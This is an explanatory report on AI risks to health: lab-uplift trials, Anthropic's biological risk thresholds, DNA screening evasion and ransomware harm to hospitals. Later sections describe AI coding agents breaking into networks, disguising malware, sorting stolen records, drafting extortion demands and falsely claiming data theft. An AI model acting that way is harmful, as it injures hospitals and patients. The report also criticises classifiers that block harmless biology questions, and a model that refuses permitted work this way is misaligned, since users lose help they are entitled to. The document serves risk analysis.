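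Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work depends on techniques such as keeping samples sterile and recognising healthy cells by eye, which video may teach better than text. The models also made mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice, often recommending the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The investigators had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so even a large effect would have overstated what a novice could do at home. However, the models date from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warned against using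 their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices, because those with institutions behind them already have the laboratory skills that most of the 153 novices lacked. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that state-backed research groups were among them. Leong's headline goes further than Anthropic did. Work that "could support" a weapon may also support a vaccine, and the company's wording leaves open what the scientists intended.

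Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company reports its judgements in the system card, a safety report published with each model.

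In 2026 Anthropic came closer to declaring that a model had crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, but did not do so. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated Claude Opus 5, from July, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and its September system card for Opus 5.5 also put that model at CB-1. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

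In the tests behind the November judgement, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on stand-in projects, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited barely relevant papers and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

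Those results suggest that the model speeds up experts considerably but cannot replace their judgement. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. He asked what score would have counted as crossing it, and doubted that this kind of test would warn of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic relied heavily on tests run by people, which are slow to repeat, and called for tests by third parties.

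The definition of CB-2 also changed during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes in Anthropic's policies, the earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model can now help well-resourced attackers significantly and remain below the threshold. Anthropic judged that this was the case for Mythos 5.

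### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to make a dangerous protein or virus usually needs DNA with the right sequence, and most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. These companies use software to compare each ordered sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous microbes. The check applies whether or not a customer used AI, and it places little burden on ordinary researchers.

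AI has weakened the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The screening software looked for resemblance to known toxins, but protein-design software can propose a protein that may work like a toxin and have a different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem was in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* and found that thousands of altered versions got past the checks. *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the researchers worked with four DNA companies to find and fix the problem. Donlon reported for the engineering site GlobalSpec that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test.

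The remaining 3% matter less than they seem to, because the researchers worked with predicted proteins and it is unclear whether these would function. The larger gap concerns entirely new proteins. A specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre on the study said that predicting which of these might be dangerous is the harder task, because there is no known toxin to compare them with.

Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, so no supplier sees an order. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who worked on the screening study, favoured having the makers of these machines check their customers, as DNA companies do. He pointed to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged such checks. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

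DNA screening has no bearing on the kind of molecule in the 2022 experiment. Chemists make small molecules from other chemicals, without DNA.

### Blocked biologists

Anthropic relies on safety classifiers for its frontier models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set them to block almost every question about biology. Fable is the same model as Mythos with these safeguards added, which lets the company offer it to everyone. When the classifiers block a question, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

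Anthropic knew that this would catch many harmless requests. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explained that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. It had decided that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that frustrating some users was acceptable to reduce that risk. At launch, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards on all subjects together triggered in under 5% of sessions. That average includes sessions that never mention biology, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists trigger the safeguards.

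Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests sometimes set off the safeguards and stopped sessions mid-task. The excessive blocking became a running joke, and one observer said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained it. Fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions, should now get an answer from Fable far more often. If the new classifier still blocks what it should, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks protected nobody.

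Professional researchers gained much less. Fable still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which companies like Insilico Medicine work on, and Anthropic said the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". If a chemist asks why a promising lung drug strains the liver, the question may look to a classifier much like one from someone who wants to cause liver damage.

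It is hard to say how much research this has delayed, because the only evidence is users' complaints and a company's count of fallbacks, neither of which shows whether any project took longer or was dropped. The loss is smaller than if requests were refused outright, because the replacement model is also capable. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which took over the blocked requests by August, as a CB-1 model too. Researchers therefore lose only the difference in capability between Fable and its replacement. That difference is largest on the most complex problems, where Anthropic believes Fable can outperform experts and where new treatments are most likely to depend on the extra capability.

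### Vetted access and control of data

Anthropic restricts its less filtered model to professionals it has checked. Its Life Sciences Verification Program loosens safeguards for approved biologists, and a separate scheme does much the same for cyber security. With the November release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos itself.

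Vetting spares a drug company most of the disruption the classifier causes. It probably works less well for a student, a small laboratory or a hospital doctor with a research idea, who may find it harder to show an established record. A check on qualifications and employers would also not obviously have excluded the scientists described in the September disclosure, whom Anthropic blocked, since a state weapons programme can supply both. Vetting therefore has to be combined with monitoring of approved users, which some researchers will dislike, particularly if their work is commercially secret.

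None of these measures would have stopped the 2022 experiment. The company ran its own model on small molecules, so it did not need a frontier model or a DNA supplier. A safeguard against that kind of misuse would have to control the trained model or its training data. Public funders have some influence here, since the US National Institutes of Health supported the work that Urbina and colleagues published. They could, for instance, require grant holders to share a toxicity model through a server that records its use rather than as a file that anyone can copy.

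Restricting toxicity data in general would do more harm than good. Drug companies and regulators use the data to predict which medicines would be harmful and keep them away from patients, and every gap makes those predictions worse. A rule limited to measurements on the most dangerous substances would harm medicine much less, because only a few drug projects need those measurements. Captopril, for example, a common treatment for high blood pressure, came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

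## What ransomware does to hospitals and their patients

Ransomware has already interrupted cancer treatment, postponed thousands of appointments and probably killed patients, whereas the 40,000 molecules in the 2022 experiment existed only on a computer. The best evidence on those deaths dates from before criminals had capable AI, which makes it a useful baseline. If AI helps criminals attack more often or more effectively, the extra harm depends on how much damage one attack does.

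### From a locked network to delayed treatment

On the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026, staff at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people, lost the use of their computers and telephones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reported that what first appeared to be a technical fault was an attack that had encrypted the hospital's databases. France's national cybersecurity agency said the attack appeared to involve ransomware. The local broadcaster RCI reported in *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque, une cellule de crise déclenchée* (2026) that imaging had also failed. The French medical magazine What's Up Doc reported in *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque en plein déménagement* (2026) that the hospital activated its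 emergency plan and cancelled the week's scheduled care.

Doctors could not open electronic records, so they might not know about a patient's allergy or last week's scan. Staff processed prescriptions by hand and collected laboratory results in person, and couriers carried paper between departments. The hospital asked patients to bring their own copies of prescriptions and test results. All of this takes more time, so the same number of staff can treat fewer people.

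The hospital kept its emergency departments, dialysis and urgent heart procedures running. It cancelled Monday's chemotherapy and suspended radiotherapy on safety grounds. A radiotherapy machine normally takes the dose and beam directions from a treatment plan stored on the network. Without the plan, staff could give the wrong dose or hit healthy tissue, so stopping was probably the safer choice. A delay of a few days matters little for many cancers, but some tumours recover during long gaps in radiotherapy.

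The hospital planned to bring its systems back gradually, after checking them for malicious software. This makes the outage longer, but reconnecting an infected system risks a second attack.

Some small hospitals cannot handle emergencies safely when they lose their connection to radiologists. In October 2026, a cyberattack hit Community Medical Center, a 24-bed hospital in Falls City, Nebraska. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reported that ambulances had to take critical patients elsewhere because the hospital had trouble sending scans to radiologists. Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri had diverted some critical patients for the same reason in August.

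*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examined 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The early manuscript used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, hospitals' outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%, the largest drop for any type of service. The number of clinicians providing care did not change, which suggests that hospitals lost the use of equipment and information rather than staff.

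On average, a ransomware attack reduces a hospital's overall patient volume by 17 to 24% in the first week, and volume recovers within three weeks, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), a blog post that reprints the published study's abstract. Some hospitals take much longer to recover.

### Ambulance diversion and neighbouring hospitals

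Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, is one of the slower cases. It first detected network trouble on 8 November 2026 and was diverting ambulances by the next morning. DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) reported that the emergency department stayed open and emergency surgery continued. The hospital cancelled major elective operations and paused non-urgent laboratory tests and scans.

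The diversion sent more patients to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, which kept accepting ambulances but asked crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when possible. More than three weeks later, on 3 December, EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reported that Monadnock was still diverting ambulances and that Cheshire wanted crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when safe.

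McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, reported that the hospital had expected to recover by 30 November, missed that date and would not give a new one. It had restored only some smaller programs. Federal law enforcement is investigating. The hospital has publicly called the event a "cyber incident", as did New Hampshire Public Radio's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026), so it may not have been ransomware, though the effect on a patient in an ambulance is the same.

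Diversion matters most to people who need treatment within minutes or hours. In the Medicare data, attacked hospitals treated 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance during the first week of an attack. The share of their inpatients admitted for a heart attack, stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) fell by about 12%. Many of the patients who went elsewhere probably had a longer journey to hospital.

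Nearby hospitals take in most of the displaced patients. McGlave and colleagues found almost no fall in emergency visits across whole hospital markets, although visits to the attacked hospitals dropped sharply. Only about 4% of US hospitals had a ransomware attack during the six years they studied, but they estimated that the attacks affected one market in four.

Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, found that emergency visits at nearby hospitals in California rose for up to four weeks after an attack. The increase peaked at 7.1% in the third week, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*, a summary of their study. An earlier study of an attack on four facilities found a 15% rise, so a large attack can affect nearby hospitals much more than the average suggests.

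The evidence on whether patients at neighbouring hospitals die as a result is mixed. In the Medicare data, deaths did not clearly rise among people who were already inpatients at the nearest hospital when the attack began. The estimated change was close to zero, with a confidence interval from about 0.9 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.9 more. *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*, a summary of an article by researchers in the field, reports their finding that, at hospitals close to one under attack, a cardiac-arrest patient's odds of surviving without severe brain damage fell by nearly 90%. That figure is very uncertain because few cardiac arrests occur during a single attack. Both results can be right, because a crowded emergency department endangers a patient whose heart has just stopped far more than someone already settled on a ward.

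Guadeloupe has fewer places to send patients than New Hampshire, where ambulance crews can drive to Keene, Manchester or Concord. The island's largest hospital has no comparable one nearby, and the closest may be a flight away.

### When the victim is a supplier

Attackers can also disrupt hospitals without entering their networks. Synnovis runs laboratory services for two of London's largest hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, as well as for local family doctors. On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin locked Synnovis's systems with ransomware. The hospitals could still open their own records, but they got blood test results much more slowly than normal.

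Blood transfusion was among the worst affected services. A laboratory normally checks a patient's blood group and finds a match, but Synnovis could do this for far fewer patients. Doctors therefore used more type O blood, which is safe for almost everyone. This used up blood that hospitals elsewhere might need, and the NHS appealed to donors across England for more. The two London trusts also postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

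In Guadeloupe, too, investigators are examining whether the attackers came in through a supplier, an IT company reportedly compromised several months earlier.

The largest known theft of health data also began at a supplier. Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims between American health care providers and insurers. Fry (2024) reported in *A Disastrous Hack* that it handles between a third and a half of all US medical claims, worth $1.5 trillion a year. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal on 12 February 2024. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. US regulators have since proposed making this second check mandatory. The attackers spent nine days inside the systems before locking them.

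UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom but did not regain control of the data. The attack exposed the information of more than 190 million people, over half the population of the United States, according to McDill (2025), writing for the University of Minnesota.

Change Healthcare does not treat patients, so the attack harmed them by disrupting payments and paperwork. Hospitals and clinics could not submit claims or collect payment, and some struggled to pay their staff. Insurers also took longer to approve treatment. In a March 2024 American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

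*Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described a study of 476 hospitals that received emergency federal payments. Their Medicare revenue was far below the previous year's until the end of March, then rose above it in April and May as delayed claims went through. A hospital with savings could wait for the delayed payments, but one without them might have to borrow or cut services. McDill reported that the federal relief did not reach hundreds of rural and unaffiliated hospitals, which tend to have the least savings.

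McGlave and colleagues estimated that the average attacked hospital also lost 0.5 to 1% of its annual revenue, not counting legal and investigation costs. This is a serious loss because most American hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits, and it may leave future patients with fewer staff or older equipment.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the published version of the Medicare study, provides the best evidence on deaths. The effect of an attack on deaths is hard to measure because an attacked hospital turns some patients away, so the patients it admits during the attack differ from its usual ones. The study therefore concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have influenced their admission.

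These patients were still sicker than average, because people with minor problems go home quickly and those in hospital on any given day include many with long, serious illnesses. Comparing them only with patients who had left in the previous five weeks would make the attack look deadlier than it was. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted that gap from the gap at the attacked hospitals. This method, called difference-in-differences, gave them their estimate of the attack's effect.

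Neprash and colleagues used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first consisted of similar hospitals in the same state but a different region, which therefore did not receive diverted patients. The second consisted of hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which guards against the possibility that attacked hospitals are unusual. The researchers then repeated both analyses without the two largest attacks. The ranges below are based on their published standard errors.

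| Comparison hospitals | Attacks included | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, same state | All | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Attacked later | All | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Similar, same state | Without the two largest | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Attacked later | Without the two largest | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

The attacks therefore seem to have caused just over one extra death for every 100 Medicare patients in hospital at the time. The true number could be less than half that or nearly twice that.

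Neprash and colleagues express the result as a 34 to 38% rise in deaths, the figure most reports quote. They get this by dividing the extra deaths by a rate of about 3.7%, roughly the death rate of all the patients in their data, most of whom had gone home before the attack. Patients who were still in hospital already had a higher risk of dying. At the comparison hospitals, their death rate was two to three percentage points higher than that of patients who had left, before any adjustment for illness. Measured against an expected death rate of about 6%, the rise is closer to 20 or 25%. The absolute figure does not depend on the choice of baseline and is safer to use.

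The effect is probably real. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and severity of the admission barely changed the estimate, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain it. In the earlier manuscript, the increase was larger in the 31 attacks that caused reported ambulance diversions or delays to scheduled care, as expected if disruption were the cause. It was also larger among Black patients, at about 2.2 extra deaths per 100.

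The early manuscript gave a lower main estimate, 0.77 extra deaths per 100, which just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version used a smaller, more closely matched set of comparison hospitals, which probably explains part of the change, but this means the result depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. The manuscript also reported no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during an attack might have died soon afterwards anyway, or slow paperwork might have kept dying patients in hospital who would otherwise have gone home. If so, the attacks shortened lives by less than the main result implies.

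The data leave out most people under 65 and older people with private Medicare plans. They also include few hospitals like Monadnock. Critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals, made up 7% of the attacked hospitals and 20% of the matched comparison group. Patients at these hospitals may fare worse because the next hospital is far away, or better because the sickest patients are usually transferred anyway. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reported that Neprash has a $2.4 million federal grant for the first study of long-term effects on rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

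### Why blame is hard to prove in one case

In September 2020, ransomware disabled the systems of the University Hospital of Düsseldorf, and the hospital stopped taking emergency patients. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, had to go to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. This delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. The attackers apparently meant to attack the university rather than its hospital. When the police told them that patients were in danger, they handed over the key to unlock the files.

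Prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide investigation into the death of a woman whose ambulance had been diverted from a hospital in Düsseldorf, and many news outlets described the case as the first death caused by ransomware. To bring that charge, the prosecutors had to show that she would have lived if the ambulance had gone to Düsseldorf. After about two months they concluded that they could not, because her condition was so serious that she would probably have died in either hospital.

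The Synnovis attack produced a stronger link between ransomware and a patient's death. King's College Hospital trust said in June 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Patient safety investigations look at what went wrong and how to prevent it. A criminal court would ask whether the patient would have survived with a prompt result, which the trust's finding of several contributing factors does not establish.

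The Medicare estimates show why such cases are so difficult. If an attack adds a little over one death to the six expected among 100 patients, about five in six of those who die during an attack would have died without it. An individual patient's chart doesn't show whether the attack caused the death. Researchers can detect the extra deaths only by counting across thousands of patients, which a prosecutor with a single patient's case cannot do. The absence of convictions for killing a patient through ransomware is therefore weak evidence that it does not happen.

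### How many attacks there are, and whether criminals used AI

The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, up from 238 in 2024. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a near doubling in one year on its own. The same article on cardiac arrests cites the security website Comparitech's count of 445 attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025. The two totals are close, though the FBI also counts attacks on other health care businesses.

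Many of these attacks do not interrupt care. Of the 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers between 2016 and 2021, 166 (44%) disrupted treatment, according to the University of Minnesota. Clinics were the most common target, and only 74 of the attacks hit hospitals. Bordeaux University Hospital disclosed a breach in the same week as the Guadeloupe attack. A group threatened to publish patients' records, but the hospital reported no effect on care.

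No investigator has publicly reported that the attackers used AI against Change Healthcare, Synnovis or the Düsseldorf hospital. At Change Healthcare, they needed only a stolen password to get in through a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The inquiries into the Guadeloupe and Monadnock attacks are still open, and no one has publicly identified the attackers in either case. Criminals could have used a language model to write a phishing email or code without leaving any sign of it on the victim's network, so the lack of reports does not rule AI out for the 2024 and 2026 attacks. AI can be ruled out more confidently for the attacks in the Medicare study, which all took place before 2022.

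The study's results therefore give a rough measure of the harm from an attack without AI. Paubox's *study ties hospital ransomware to 38 mortality increase*, a blog post by a company that sells secure email, cites an earlier estimate by the same researchers that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That averages about 0.6 to 0.9 deaths per attack across 74 attacks on hospitals.

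If a fifth of the 460 attacks in 2025 hit hospitals, as in the earlier period, there were about 90 such attacks, and they would have caused roughly 50 to 85 deaths among the same group of patients. An AI tool that let criminals carry out 10% more attacks of the same kind would then add between five and nine deaths a year. These estimates are illustrative and leave out a good deal, including harm to younger patients, people whose ambulances had to travel further and people whose cancer treatment started late.

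It also assumes that attacks stay the same size. The attacks on Change Healthcare and on Falls City's 24-bed hospital each count as one incident in any tally. If AI mainly helps criminals break into large suppliers, the number of attacks could stay level while the harm to patients grows.

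## Data theft and extortion carried out with AI agents

In data extortion, criminals copy a hospital's records and demand payment for not publishing them, without locking its computers. The hospital keeps running, so patients may learn of the attack only weeks later, when the hospital writes to tell them their medical records were stolen. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed a data extortion campaign in which an AI agent carried out much of the attack.

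### The GTG-2002 campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs programs to reach a goal the user sets in plain language. The targets included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The criminal stole patient information and other records but encrypted nothing, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

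The agent worked at every stage of the crime. It searched the internet for organisations with weak remote access, helped break in, collected passwords and explored the networks. It also wrote malicious software and disguised it from antivirus programs. After the files were stolen, it sorted thousands of personal records and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It drafted ransom notes that gave each victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and made threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.

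The person decided to commit the crime, chose which kinds of target to prioritise and listed preferred methods in a file of standing instructions. The file also falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic described these instructions as only a guide. The agent decided how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the demands.

Anthropic did not name the victims, say how many were hospitals, or report whether anyone paid. It is the only source for the campaign because it held the logs. News reports, such as one in The Japan Times, repeated its figures.

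### What stolen medical records are worth to an extortionist

A hospital with good backups can refuse to pay for the key to its locked files, but backups don't prevent the publication of stolen records. Ransomware gangs therefore often steal records before locking any files, then demand a further payment to keep the records private, which the American Hospital Association calls "the double extortion". GTG-2002 demanded payment to keep stolen data private without locking any files. The Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report* predicted that extortion by data theft would keep growing in 2026.

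The ransom depends on how much the hospital would lose if the stolen data were published, which can be far more than other criminals would pay for the data. Hackers have already exposed more health records than there are Americans, so another copy of someone's date of birth and insurance number may be worth little to an identity thief. But the hospital still faces angry patients, lawsuits and regulators.

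Claude Code also drew up "profit plans" for GTG-2002 that listed several ways to make money from the same data, including blackmailing the organisation, selling the data and extorting the people named in it. In a sample plan that Anthropic reconstructed, the people to be extorted were a victim organisation's major donors. At a hospital, the equivalent would be patients with a psychiatric diagnosis or HIV. A person would need weeks to find them among thousands of files and write to each one, but an agent could do it much faster. Anthropic did not report that GTG-2002 extorted individuals.

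A hospital that pays gets only a promise from the thieves, as UnitedHealth learned after the Change Healthcare attack. American hospitals must also notify patients of a breach whether or not they pay, so paying may limit how widely the records spread but cannot keep the breach secret.

Criminals who use AI agents may extort victims over data they never obtained. In July 2026, HIPAA Journal described a ransomware attack that an AI agent ran entirely without human intervention. The agent left a note claiming to have copied the victim's data before it destroyed the database, but, according to Paubox, researchers found no sign of any transfer. A hospital in that position could pay to suppress records that nobody holds, and even the criminal might not know that the data was never copied.

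### Agent-run breaches in 2026

The human work behind each break-in fell sharply during 2026. Early in the year, the security company Gambit described an attacker who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against Mexican government bodies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reported that the attacker reached 37 database servers in the state of Jalisco, with health records and data on victims of domestic violence. Paubox listed Mexico City's health department among the targets and reported over 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, so a person was evidently steering the agent closely.

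By September, an operator could attack hundreds of companies with a few prompts each. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written for Gambit, reconstructs a campaign against online retailers from the criminal's server. The operator ran three open-source agent programs, which anyone can download and change. Between 10 and 15 September, the agents launched 105 attacks and got into at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, which began in July, they took more than 600,000 payment card records from two companies.

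The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of scanning one target. About one attack in four succeeded, so a break-in probably cost closer to $100, which is still very little. In some cases the agent also deleted the victim's data while cleaning up. At a hospital, that could cause an outage as well as a theft.

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, October 2026), which carried a Reuters investigation, described a hacker whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried over 1,200 sites, typically took about 23 hours for a successful break-in, and used about $5,000 worth of computing.

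The hacker entered company websites, but Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took. The manufacturer Deere found no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support pages. This hacker and the September operator both wrote in Chinese and used an agent program called Cairn, so the two campaigns may be connected.

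The case reported in Spain is smaller and less certain. On 14 September, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) published *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, announcing the first breach notified to it in which an AI agent had apparently carried out the attack. The agent logged in, searched the application for flaws on its own, changed personal data and opened invoices. This account comes from the organisation that suffered the breach, and the agency had not yet analysed it. Earlier cases may have gone unrecognised or unreported.

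Health care has been only a minor part of the latest campaigns. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described the theft of 737,793 card numbers from three payment companies in November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) noted that a pharmacy network's payment portal and a British online pharmacy were also exposed.

| Campaign | Disclosed | Organisations affected | Known health care victims |
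|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | August 2025 | At least 17 | Several providers, unnamed |
| Mexican government | Early 2026 | Federal, state and city bodies | State servers with health records |
| Online retailers | September 2026 | At least 27 in six days | None named |
| Spanish breach | September 2026 | 1 | Sector not disclosed |
| Company websites | October 2026 | More than 100 | None among those named |
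| Payment companies | November 2026 | 3 robbed, 6 others exposed or entered | Pharmacy payment portal, online pharmacy |

The criminals behind the largest campaigns wanted payment cards, so they searched for online shops. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that probably belonged to criminals. The busiest group had set up over 1,100 attack projects, mainly to get into online shops and payment systems. The absence of hospitals from the targets therefore reflects what the criminals were looking for more than how well hospitals defend themselves. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group whose roughly 50 targets included health care organisations.

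These accounts also come from an unusual sample of criminals. Researchers found several of the campaigns because the operators had left their servers open to the internet, so the sample would miss more careful attackers. Gambit, SOCRadar and Fagerland's company, NorForge, are security companies that benefit from public concern about such attacks, although they had the attackers' files to support their main findings.

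### How much AI adds to cybercrime

On one reading of these cases, AI lets a single unskilled attacker do much more. Anthropic argued after GTG-2002 that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. The October campaign is good evidence for this, since no one person could probe 1,200 websites by hand in a few weeks. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, was also impressed by the quality of the work. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, referring to beginners who run other people's tools. When the agents found no weakness in one company's main application, they searched for related systems and got in through one of them after hours of trial and error.

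There is stronger evidence that these attackers worked alone than that they were unskilled. GTG-2002 gave the agent detailed methods, which suggests someone who already had the skills. Russian-speaking extortionists who broke into seven companies with Cursor, another AI coding tool, had to rework many commands that failed at first. In eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, Sela estimated that the tool made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster", which is useful to a criminal but far from a replacement for skill.

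AI may change the number of attacks more than the kind, since criminals were already getting into health systems with stolen passwords, as they did at Change Healthcare. They also got in through suppliers. According to the Indiana council, Union Health System had to report a breach affecting 263,000 patients because attackers had broken into its records supplier, Oracle Health, though not into Union's own systems.

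Many of the AI cases started in equally ordinary ways. Anthropic found that most intrusions by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it, began with compromised credentials. The agent in the July ransomware attack used a flaw for which a fix had existed for over a year. According to Vázquez Paredes's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (2026), Spain's data protection agency took the view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) likewise described Anthropic's cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones.

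The broadest data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to prepare tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which supports the more modest reading of AI's role. However, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more of them used AI during live break-ins. Better detection may explain part of the rise. An attacker's technical skill was also a weak predictor of the rest of the risk score, which fits the view that unskilled people can gain a lot from AI.

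For hospitals, the second reading seems right about how attackers get in. AI still matters, because a large enough change in the volume of attacks alters who is worth attacking. A criminal who has to spend days on each target will prefer a big hospital or supplier. The October hacker spent about $4 on each site tried. At that price, trying all 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey of AI use would cost about $9,000, and a 24-bed hospital would cost as much to try as a large one. The comparison is rough because a hospital's public website is usually separate from its patient records, and getting from one to the other would cost more.

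AI may also change what criminals do with data after they steal it. They have long been able to copy more than they could read. With an AI agent to sort the data, they can find the most damaging records, base their demand on the victim's finances and move on to the next organisation.

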